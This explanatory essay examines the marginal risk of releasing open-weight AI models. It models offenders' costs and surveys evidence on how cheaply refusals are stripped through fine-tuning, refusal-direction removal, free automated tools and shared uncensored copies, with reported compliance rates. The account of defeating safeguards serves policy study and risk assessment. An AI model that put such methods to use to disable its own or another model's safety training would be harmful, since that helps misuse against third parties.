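# Malicious Modification of Open-Weight AI Models: Intent, Effort and the Marginal Risk of Release

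## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, while the leading DeepSeek and Kimi models, from two Chinese companies, are open-weight. Anyone who downloads a model can also alter it to do harm, by removing its refusals or by training it further for harmful work. This is called malicious modification, and researchers and governments have disputed for years how much danger it adds.

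In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, notes that Anthropic and Nvidia both have a financial stake in the outcome.

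### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of fixed parameters over many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nearly all the parameters are weights, which set how strongly each part of the input counts towards the result, and most writers use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them over an enormous number of examples. The weights end up holding what the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and how to respond to users.

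A model's weights are distributed as a file or a set of files. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters was a 167-gigabyte download. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because developers round each parameter to save space. At the same rate, a model with 27 billion parameters would take up about 15 gigabytes, less than many video games, and one with 2.8 trillion would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

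To run a downloaded model, a user loads its weights into the memory of fast processors, either their own or rented, and uses a program to do the calculation. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Small models can still be capable. In August 2026, according to Willison, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 came within one point of a Z.ai model almost thirty times its size on a widely used index of general ability. For the largest models, though, hardware is an obstacle. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Amazon tuned it for its own chips, so it was unclear at its release how easily other firms could run it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

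People can also use an open-weight model through a hosting company, without downloading it. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by an independent testing company, lists more than a dozen firms that run Kimi K3.1 Pro for paying customers. As with a closed model, the company running the service decides which checks, if any, to apply.

### Open-weight and open-source

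Companies and journalists often call all these models "open source", though most are less open than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to supply the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing only the weights does not meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. Fuller releases do exist. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code.

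Someone intent on misusing a model gains little from having its training data and code as well as its weights. The data and code would let them rebuild the model from scratch, at the original expense, but the weights are enough to repurpose it. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to weights, rather than openness in general, as the thing to govern. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence for its open-weight models explicitly prohibited military use, but the paper cites allegations that people in China used them for military purposes anyway.

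At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matches a score a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Most of the other strong open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba.

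### Safeguards inside the file and around it

Developers make a model safer to use in two quite different places, and a release treats the two differently.

Refusal training happens before release. The developer shows the model many harmful requests together with the refusals it should give, or rewards it for declining, until it declines similar requests without being told to. This training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, rather than adding a separate module that could be left out of the release. A person who runs an unaltered copy at home will therefore usually get the same refusals as a customer of the developer's own service. But anyone who downloads the weights can also edit them. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise but has lately become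 far more accessible. People who remove them can also share the uncensored copies with others who could not do it themselves.

Service-level safeguards are separate from a model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. They include filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns over time, identity checks and account bans. These safeguards work because every request passes through the developer's computers. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut accounts down.

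An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. Once the weights are published, people who run the model privately avoid the deployment and monitoring safeguards and can tamper with those added in training. A developer can try to compensate by making the model less capable in dangerous areas. Moonshot did something similar when it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

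The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that studied open-weight models in 2024, observed that users also get round the safeguards on closed models, either with cleverly worded requests or by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own service. But the developer of a closed model can see such attempts and respond to them.

### Fine-tuning

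Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It works much like the original training, in which a program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. The original training starts from random weights and needs trillions of tokens of text to teach the model language, facts and programming. Fine-tuning keeps this knowledge and only has to change how the model uses it, which takes far less text. The computation required grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so fine-tuning a model on ten million tokens takes about a millionth of the computation needed to train it on ten trillion. Common methods reduce the computation further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

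Most fine-tuning serves ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model a language that its training data neglected or a law firm's house style. But it is just as cheap for anyone who wants to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also damage refusals unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small changes that looked harmless and that standard tests often failed to flag.

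### What the developer gives up

A developer that runs its own model can study how people use it, but it receives no usage data from copies on private machines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that oversight then depends on users being open about what they do, and that the people of most concern will not be. The developer also cannot ban anyone from using these copies, because there is no account to close.

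If someone finds a trick that defeats a closed model's refusals, the developer can fix the model overnight for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that malicious users have a reason to keep the flawed version.

The developer also cannot recall the model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, could remove the files, but anyone who already had them could keep sharing them by other routes. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where sharing can be stopped. Copies also multiply quickly. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within a month of the release of its weights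 on 4 September 2026. Some of these may be repeat downloads by the same organisation, but a recall would have to reach every copy. The NTIA considers very large or heavily used models a partial exception, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands can have some effect.

A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but a release cannot be undone. The company also has to judge the risk in advance, by testing a model that other people will later alter. Seger and colleagues stress that a model that behaves well under restricted access may not behave well after release, because outsiders can fine-tune it and connect it to other tools in ways that no developer could have tried beforehand.

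One answer is to release in stages, offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights only after problems have had time to surface. The NTIA quotes an estimate that useful research on a model's effects takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. Moonshot left little time by that standard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own service on 23 October 2026, going by the date of Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November.

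### What users gain

Millions of people use open-weight models when they could use a closed one, often a better one. Privacy is among the main reasons. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines need not send patient records or accounts to an outside company. Open-weight models can also cost less. Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Willison put only slightly ahead of it on an independent index, and once the weights are public, other hosts can compete on price. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers wanted the control that comes with running a model on their own hardware or adapting it with their own data.

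Independence from the provider matters most to people the large companies do not serve. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. No supplier can raise the price of that model, retire it or cut the farmers off. Researchers also benefit, because they can inspect the model, test it without asking permission and publish what they find. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count this freedom to study and test among the advantages of open weights for managing risk, but they also warn that such models spread irreversibly. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is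 that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

Getting these benefits takes work. Mozilla reports that in a survey conducted for it, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The obstacle they named most often was the cost of computing. Criminals face some of the same difficulties, but a fraudster who needs a model to work for one evening can manage with much less than a company that needs it to work every day.

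It is also hard to keep the benefits without the dangers, because both come largely from the same properties. Running a model privately protects a patient's records, but it hides an extortionist's requests just as well. People who are free to modify a model can adapt it to work in Māori or to write malware.

### From a download to a harm

A download leads to harm only if the person who made it wants to do damage, can use the model's output to do it, and thinks it worth the trouble, so the 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 are not a count of attacks. Even when harm follows, it counts against the release only if it would not have happened otherwise. The same person might have persuaded a closed model to help, used an older open-weight model already in circulation, or managed with a search engine. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond these alternatives.

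## How intent, skill and effort turn potential harm into realised harm

A model's potential harm is the harm it could do in the hands of a capable person who wanted to cause it. Its realised harm depends on who has the model, what they want, how skilled they are and how much effort they will make. A simple calculation shows how these factors combine, and why a small change in the effort required can matter more than a large change in what the model can do.

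### Intent, skill and effort

Intent means aiming to cause harm, or pursuing another goal by means one knows will cause harm. A fraudster who only wants the money, and does not wish the victim ill, still has intent. Someone who strips a model's refusals and asks it about nerve agents may only be curious whether it will answer, but a log of their conversation might look the same as that of someone who would use the answer to poison people. Intent also varies in strength, so not everyone fits neatly into "harmless" or "malicious". Many people would do something petty and harmful if it took one click but not if it took a weekend.

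Skill is what a person can do with their own knowledge and practice. It includes knowing how to work with AI models, for example how to fine-tune one, and knowing the field where the harm takes place, such as virology or banking systems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, distinguishes these two kinds of skill from each other and from resources, which are organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One type of attacker, which Zhang takes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, is a single person with proficiency in information security (skill) and a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment (resources). A language model can make up for some missing skill but not for the lack of a laboratory. Zhang's attributes leave out intent and describe what people could do if they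 were already hostile.

Effort is the time, attention and trouble that a person puts into an attempt. A skilled person needs less of it for the same task. Effort is different from money, though people can often trade one for the other. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights do not eliminate cost. A user avoids the fees for a hosted model but has to provide the computing, engineering, maintenance and checking of results. Some of this takes money, such as rent on processors, and some takes someone's time. The money needed falls gradually as hardware gets cheaper, but the effort needed can fall suddenly when someone else does the work and shares it for free.

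AI companies are often vague about who they have in mind when they test for misuse. In April 2026, Zhang collected every description of people who might misuse the models from the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic described someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described nobody in particular. That makes the test results hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't help an expert may still greatly help a beginner. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, though they have the least control over their models after release.

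### A rule for who acts

Suppose that a person would gain g from a successful harm, either in dollars or in something they value as much as that many dollars. They can choose among several routes, each with a chance of success p and a cost c. The cost covers money, effort (priced at what the person's time is worth to them) and the risk of getting caught, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment would be. A route is then worth

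p × g − c

to that person. They pick the route with the highest value, and they act only if that value is positive.

The condition for acting is equivalent to g > c/p, so a person whose gain is below this threshold on every route does not act. Stronger intent means a higher g. Skill raises p and lowers c, and effort is part of c. An AI model can change p and c a great deal, but it mostly leaves g unchanged, because few people become more motivated to rob someone when a new model is released.

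The idea comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a paper first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Together, people's choices determine the supply of offences, which grows when offending becomes easier or safer. Becker's supply depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and all other influences combined, such as what the person could earn legally. Becker also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in US states, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for AI misuse, longer prison sentences would be a poor replacement for the monitoring that a developer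 gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

The rule requires only that people as a group become less likely to act as c rises, so it can hold even if, as is reasonable to suspect, a stalker or a terrorist calculates nothing. Becker wrote that the approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. Ehrlich, another economist of crime, argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that people who commit even the most reprehensible acts can still make self-serving choices. The rule is least informative about someone who would act regardless of c, but it still correctly predicts that they will act, because their g is so large that c hardly matters.

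### An invented example

Suppose a population contains 10,000 idle actors who value success at $50, 500 motivated actors who value it at $2,000, and 5 determined actors who value it at $1 million. All the figures are made up. The table gives the value of each route, p × g − c, to one member of each group.

| Route | Idle (g = $50) | Motivated (g = $2,000) | Determined (g = $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
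| No AI (p = 0.5, c = $5,000) | −$4,975 | −$4,000 | $495,000 |
| Closed model (p = 0.3, c = $500) | −$485 | $100 | $299,500 |
| Open model, modified alone (p = 0.4, c = $300) | −$280 | $500 | $399,700 |
| Ready-made modified copy (p = 0.4, c = $10) | $10 | $790 | $399,990 |

Before any open release, only the first two routes are available. The idle do nothing. The motivated use the closed model, although they barely gain from doing so, and 150 of them succeed. The determined do best without AI because they care far more about the chance of success than about $5,000. They add 2.5 expected successes, bringing the total to 152.5.

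Now a developer releases an open model that each person has to modify for themselves. The motivated switch to it, and their successes rise to 200. The idle still find modifying it too much trouble, and the determined ignore it, so the total is 202.5.

Then someone publishes a ready-made modified copy. It is no more capable than the versions people were making for themselves, but it costs $10 to use. All 10,000 idle actors now find it worth trying, and 4,000 of them succeed. The total rises to 4,202.5. Nearly all the extra harm occurs because the entry price falls from $750 to $25, which is below the $50 that success is worth to the largest group.

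The result is sensitive to some of the inputs. If success were worth $20 to the idle instead of $50, none of them would act and the total would stay at 202.5. In a real population people's gains would vary, so harm would rise more gradually, and fastest where the falling entry price made trying worthwhile for many people. The result also depends on the closed model's safeguards. If they cut its p from 0.3 to 0.2, the motivated would give up on it and the total before release would be only 2.5. The same open model, modified alone, would then add 200 successes instead of 50. Better safeguards on closed models would therefore make the release look worse even if the released model stayed the same.

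*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a more elaborate model with a similar division. Sophisticated adversaries look for substitutes while a developer withholds its AI model, whereas opportunistic ones become more numerous as access gets easier. For any group, an immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to its expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the AI model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise have found a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, the release adds only about 39% of the AI model's usefulness to them after one year, because by then they would probably have found something as good. Opportunists have little access to substitutes, so the release adds almost all of the AI model's usefulness to them.

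Commey's model also gives a reason to train refusals into an open model. A skilled user can remove them, but many opportunists will not bother. In the invented example, this deterrent is the difference between paying $300 and paying $10, and it disappears once somebody shares a modified copy. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that the best policy depended strongly on the amount of opportunistic misuse. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Commey cautions that these shares depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities.

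### When some successes are far worse than others

Starting an epidemic does far more harm than defrauding one person, so successes should not all count the same, as they have so far. Expected harm is the number of people acting, multiplied by their chance of success and by the damage each success does.

Suppose that the open model also helps the determined group, raising their p from 0.5 to 0.6. With five people, that adds half a success, compared with 4,050 extra successes in the other groups. If each success by a determined actor does 100,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, that half does as much damage as 50,000 ordinary successes, or about twelve times all the other extra harm combined.

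Researchers can measure changes in petty crime from complaints, police reports and victim surveys, because there are thousands of offences to count. A rise from 2.5 to 3 expected successes would barely show in the number of successes, because five people who each try once will most often produce two or three with or without the model's help. For rare and severe harms like this, of which biological weapons are the leading example, researchers have to test what the model adds to find out whether p has risen, rather than wait and count disasters.

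The number of attempts and their severity may also rise together. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. Its author expects AI to make such attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and governments to clamp down after the first small ones. This fits the rule above, since a higher p lowers the barrier to entry and brings in people who would not have tried before. But the expected clampdown is reassuring only if the small attacks come first, and the author admits that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack while its help is still modest.

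### The case for blaming bad actors

If harm requires a person who chooses to do it, perhaps the person is the problem and the release is not. Many defenders of open models hold some version of this view. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model does no deliberate harm until a person decides to use it for harm.
2. Most people who decide to do so lack the materials, money or practical ability to carry it out, and a release does not give them these.
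3. The people who do have them could cause the same harm with a closed model, a search engine or no AI at all.
4. So a release adds little harm, and responsibility belongs to the people who misuse the model.

In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue that the risk from an open model depends on the context, the people involved and their resources in the real world. They list "malevolent use by bad actors", such as personalised scams, targeted harassment and sexually explicit content, as one of the two main ways that AI causes harm, along with bad advice to vulnerable people. They also accept that people can fine-tune open models to produce unsafe content and that developers cannot withdraw a model once it is public. But they reject the idea that the developer has to solve every safety problem. A model may make no difference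 to someone who could find the same information on the web, or who pays little attention to what it tells them. Internet providers, social media companies and the police also protect people.

The longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), goes further, arguing that harm depends on "the capacity to act upon" information rather than on access to it, and that this capacity is the same for open and closed models.

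Step 1 is true of deliberate misuse by definition, but it is little help in estimating how much harm results, because it held both when the invented example produced 152.5 successes and when it produced 4,202.5.

The claim about capacity is strongest for physical weapons. Eiras and colleagues distinguish "material" risks, where the hard part is getting controlled substances and equipment, from "informational" ones such as fraud and fake images. They rate the skills and resources needed for a large-scale nuclear, biological or chemical attack "very high", those for a deepfake aimed at one individual "low", and those for financial fraud against an individual "low-medium". They rate informational attacks "very high" only when someone carries them out at scale. But many small attackers can together cause large-scale harm. The 4,000 successes by idle actors in the example are 4,000 separate attacks,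 each by someone with little skill or money. For a fake image, most of the capacity to act is the ability to make the image, which the model supplies.

Claims about what people cannot do with AI also go out of date. In 2024, Eiras and colleagues wrote that advanced open models added little risk of cyberattack, in part because there was no evidence that AI could find previously unknown software flaws. By August 2026, Astral Codex Ten was describing AI systems as very good at hacking, and perhaps superhuman.

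Some people would have done the same harm without the release, and others would not. In the example, the determined would have, because they ignore the open model until it improves their odds. Among the motivated, 150 of the 200 successes would have happened anyway. The idle would not have done the harm without the release, because they had no other route worth taking.

Even if a release adds harm, the developer is not necessarily to blame. Seger and colleagues, who think that some highly capable models should stay closed, say in a footnote that open-sourcing is "not to blame" for malicious use. They are concerned that open-sourcing spreads dangerous capabilities and lowers the barriers to using them. The objections to the bad-actor argument address both blame and causal contribution, which are separate questions.

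### Lower costs create new offenders

On Becker's account, offenders are people whose gains from an offence currently exceed its costs, rather than a fixed group of "bad actors" who would be bad whatever tools they had. Lowering the costs therefore adds offenders who would not otherwise have offended.

Defenders of open release can reply that these people are also the easiest to deter. In the example, using the ready-made copy is worth only $10 to an idle actor. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 fine would cancel out that benefit and bring the total back to 202.5. On this view, the sensible policy is to prosecute misuse rather than restrict the technology.

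The reply is good when victims notice the harm and police can trace it to someone within their reach, but weaker when the offender is anonymous or abroad. Catching people also costs money, as Becker emphasised, and police need staff to maintain even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each of a large number of offenders. Deterrence also does little about the rare, severe cases, because a $10,000 fine is small to someone who values success at $1 million.

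### One person's work serves many

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will not have "the skill or incentive" to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. However, once one capable person has shared an uncensored copy, the average user's lack of skill no longer protects against misuse.

The person who modifies the model need not be malicious. A hobbyist annoyed by refusals might supply the skill and effort, a website might host the modified copy, and a stranger might supply the intent. None of them is the skilled and determined attacker described in the argument.

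Methods developed on open-weight models can also work on closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe 2023 research that used open-weight models to develop a way of defeating refusals that worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. An open release can therefore reduce the effort needed to misuse a closed model, or make the attempt more likely to succeed.

One answer is that intermediaries can also limit misuse. Eiras and colleagues want developers and the sites that host models to follow responsible release and access policies, and a site can take down a copy designed for abuse. Casual users then need more effort to find the copy, but people who already have it can keep using it.

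People who share a modified model can share only what is in the file, which doesn't include laboratory equipment, practical skill or stolen passwords. Seger and colleagues note that removing a safeguard is also easier than adding a dangerous ability, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. So one person's modification helps others most with harms for which the model's output is nearly all they need, and less with harms that still require difficult steps afterwards. But anyone who did add a dangerous ability could share it just as easily.

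### Foreseeable misuse

If a teenager steals a car that its driver left running outside a school and then crashes it, most people would put some of the blame on the driver, because the theft was easy to foresee and prevent. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position in that they know some users will strip the refusals from whatever they release, though they may not know who will do it or what will follow.

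Researchers disagree about how much responsibility this creates. Seger and colleagues call for clear legislation to hold developers liable for the impacts of their systems. Eiras and colleagues argue that developers should not be liable for improper or illegal use of a model unless they built it to encourage such use, because liability would restrict open development. Özcan and colleagues would share the work among several parties, with safeguards, regulation of how people use models, and investment in society's ability to cope. They warn that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

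People who argue against holding developers responsible for misuse often compare AI models with other general-purpose tools. Knife makers are not held responsible for stabbings, nor are Linux's programmers for criminals who run servers on it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, begins with the open-source software pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only under companies' tight control. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories when Jensen Huang shared the letter that day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI, and quotes the letter's point that closed models can also be breached and misused.

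The comparison is fair in important ways. Most people use open-weight models for ordinary purposes, as they do knives and Linux, and both defenders and attackers use them. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in 2026, its staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened, as Willison recounts. When they reported the break-in, they did not know whether the attacker had used an open or closed model. This is a single case, but it shows a drawback of safeguards that the invented example, which has no defenders, leaves out.

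The comparison with ordinary software is also weak when it comes to fixing flaws. When someone finds a flaw in software, the developers can usually write a complete fix and send it out automatically, which is a large part of why openness has tended to help defenders. Seger and colleagues tentatively argue that openness will help defenders less with capable AI models, because the models' flaws are harder to repair and their developers cannot make anyone install the improved version.

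General-purpose products are not exempt from control either. Explosives have everyday uses in mining and quarrying, but governments license them because the worst misuse is so bad. Car makers fit locks even though they are not to blame for theft. What people expect of a maker depends on how bad the misuse could be and how much it would cost to make misuse harder. An AI developer can also take precautions, such as testing a modified version of the model before release or leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

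Another reply is that if one developer holds back, another will publish something similar. Astral Codex Ten sums up this position as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This may well be true in a particular case, and one more open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. But the argument excuses too much, because every developer in a group could use it even though the group as a whole made the harm possible.

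A developer can fairly be held responsible only for the harm that its release adds and that it could have foreseen and prevented by reasonable measures. In the invented example, excluding rare and severe cases, the release adds 50 successes if every user has to modify the model alone and 4,050 if one person's modified copy reaches everyone. Which figure is closer to reality depends on how hard it is to remove a model's refusals and who has to do it.

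## Removing a model's refusals: the cost and who pays it

Anyone with a cheap laptop can now remove the refusals from a small open-weight model in minutes. Few people who want an uncensored model need to do this themselves, because others have already put thousands online. This is much closer to the case in the invented example where one person's copy reaches everyone than to the case where each user works alone. The resemblance is weaker for the largest models, which hardly anyone can run at home, and for harms that require much more than getting a model to answer.

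### Why a small change is enough

Refusal training makes a model tend to decline requests that look harmful, but it does not delete the information about explosives or fraud already stored in the model. Someone who wants an answer only has to weaken that tendency.

The tendency to refuse also has a simple basis inside the model. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). People can also fine-tune a model on examples of compliance. Both changes are permanent, whereas a cleverly worded request has to work again each time.

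### What removal costs

Researchers had already shown in October 2023 that removing a model's refusals was cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes two of their results. One team needed ten examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning to strip the safety behaviour from a commercial model that its developer was still running. Another used a single graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%.

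The bigger change since then has been in the expertise required. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR for its story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Free programs have since automated the work, and Schwartz said that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can run them. Schwartz has a reason to stress the danger, because Alice sells protection against misuse, but the developer of one of these free programs also promotes it as a way for ordinary people to get unrestricted models. A $400 laptop can hold only a small model, but changing a model of that size yourself is now nearly as easy as downloading a changed copy. The $300 that the invented example assigned to modifying a model alone is therefore probably too high.

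Larger models are harder to change, but Hadley reports that people have removed the refusals from large open-weight models within days of their release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. In July 2026, Hadley wrote that it was not publicly known whether the newest releases would resist such removal. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version. The advertisement shows how quickly people try, though it does not prove that the copy works as described.

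Models usually answer many more unsafe requests once their refusals are removed. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Counting partial answers as compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as others with 70 billion. Hadley tested two uncensored copies on requests for help with terrorism, and they complied 89% and 100% of the time.

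However, someone willing to lie about their purpose can often get an answer without removing a model's refusals. Hadley's full test covered 27 models, including those two copies, and most were open-weight. Across all 27, compliance rose from 17% when the person asking stated a harmful purpose to 42% when they claimed to be a researcher.

### What happens to the model's other abilities

Removing a model's refusals is of little use if it also ruins the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of modified open-weight models, is narrower than the publicity about it suggests. In August 2026, news reports said that researchers had made every open-weight model they tested comply with harmful requests without losing ability. The University of Waterloo, one of the institutions involved, said in a press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*,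 that all 21 of the "leading" models in the study could be modified to bypass their safety protections.

The researchers took 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. They tampered with each model using nine methods, two of which imitated innocent fine-tuning, and tried 40 configurations of each method, for a total of about 7,500 attempts. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They measured general ability with 560 questions from a test of knowledge and reasoning, and set aside any version that had lost more than 10% of the original model's score.

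Within that limit, the most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so tampering did not account for all of this. Even benign fine-tuning raised scores, with little loss of ability.

"Without losing ability" therefore means losing no more than a tenth of the score on one test. Careless removal can do much more damage. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%. Hadley also cautions that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and often makes them perform worse.

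The 21 models were not the most capable ones either. Amazon's Ergo is more than a hundred times larger than any of them. The researchers also ran a few tests on bigger models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93, both slightly higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same treatment, so size alone gave no protection up to 70 billion parameters. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

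Few people would make hundreds of attempts to find the version of a model that complies most and loses the least capability, but if one person does and shares the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

### Change it, download it or rent it

Someone who wants an uncensored model can remove the refusals themselves, download a copy that someone else has changed, or pay to use a copy on someone else's machines. Each option after the first shifts more of the effort to other people.

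By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. NPR gives a figure of about 600 for 2024, but that covers only models made with one particular method. Sokhansanj used broader search terms, which also picked up models for role-play, and found 8,608 collections of files as early as September 2025. That was less than half a percent of everything on the site. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the collections used a format designed for consumer hardware. Anyone who can install a program and choose a file can use one of these copies without knowing how the refusals were removed.

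A few people do most of this work. Of the 1,303 accounts that Sokhansanj identified, 20 supplied 85.8% of the downloads and one supplied over a fifth. Most appeared to belong to individuals or small teams.

Removal costs very little per user when so many people share the result. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, or about 5,500 for each collection whose download count is known. If every collection had cost $200 to make, as the 70-billion-parameter removal did in 2023, each download would have cost under four cents. Making removal a hundred times more expensive would raise this to about $3.60. These are averages, and a rarely downloaded copy would cost far more per user. But because many users can share one volunteer's work, a defence built into the weights has to defeat the most capable volunteer, not the average user.

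The volunteer's reasons can also differ greatly from the user's. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free program for removing refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" currently decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. In the rule for who acts, the gain g for someone like Weidmann could come from principle, curiosity or the approval of other enthusiasts. A volunteer may therefore do the work without gaining anything from a crime, and threatening to punish crimes committed with the model will not necessarily stop them.

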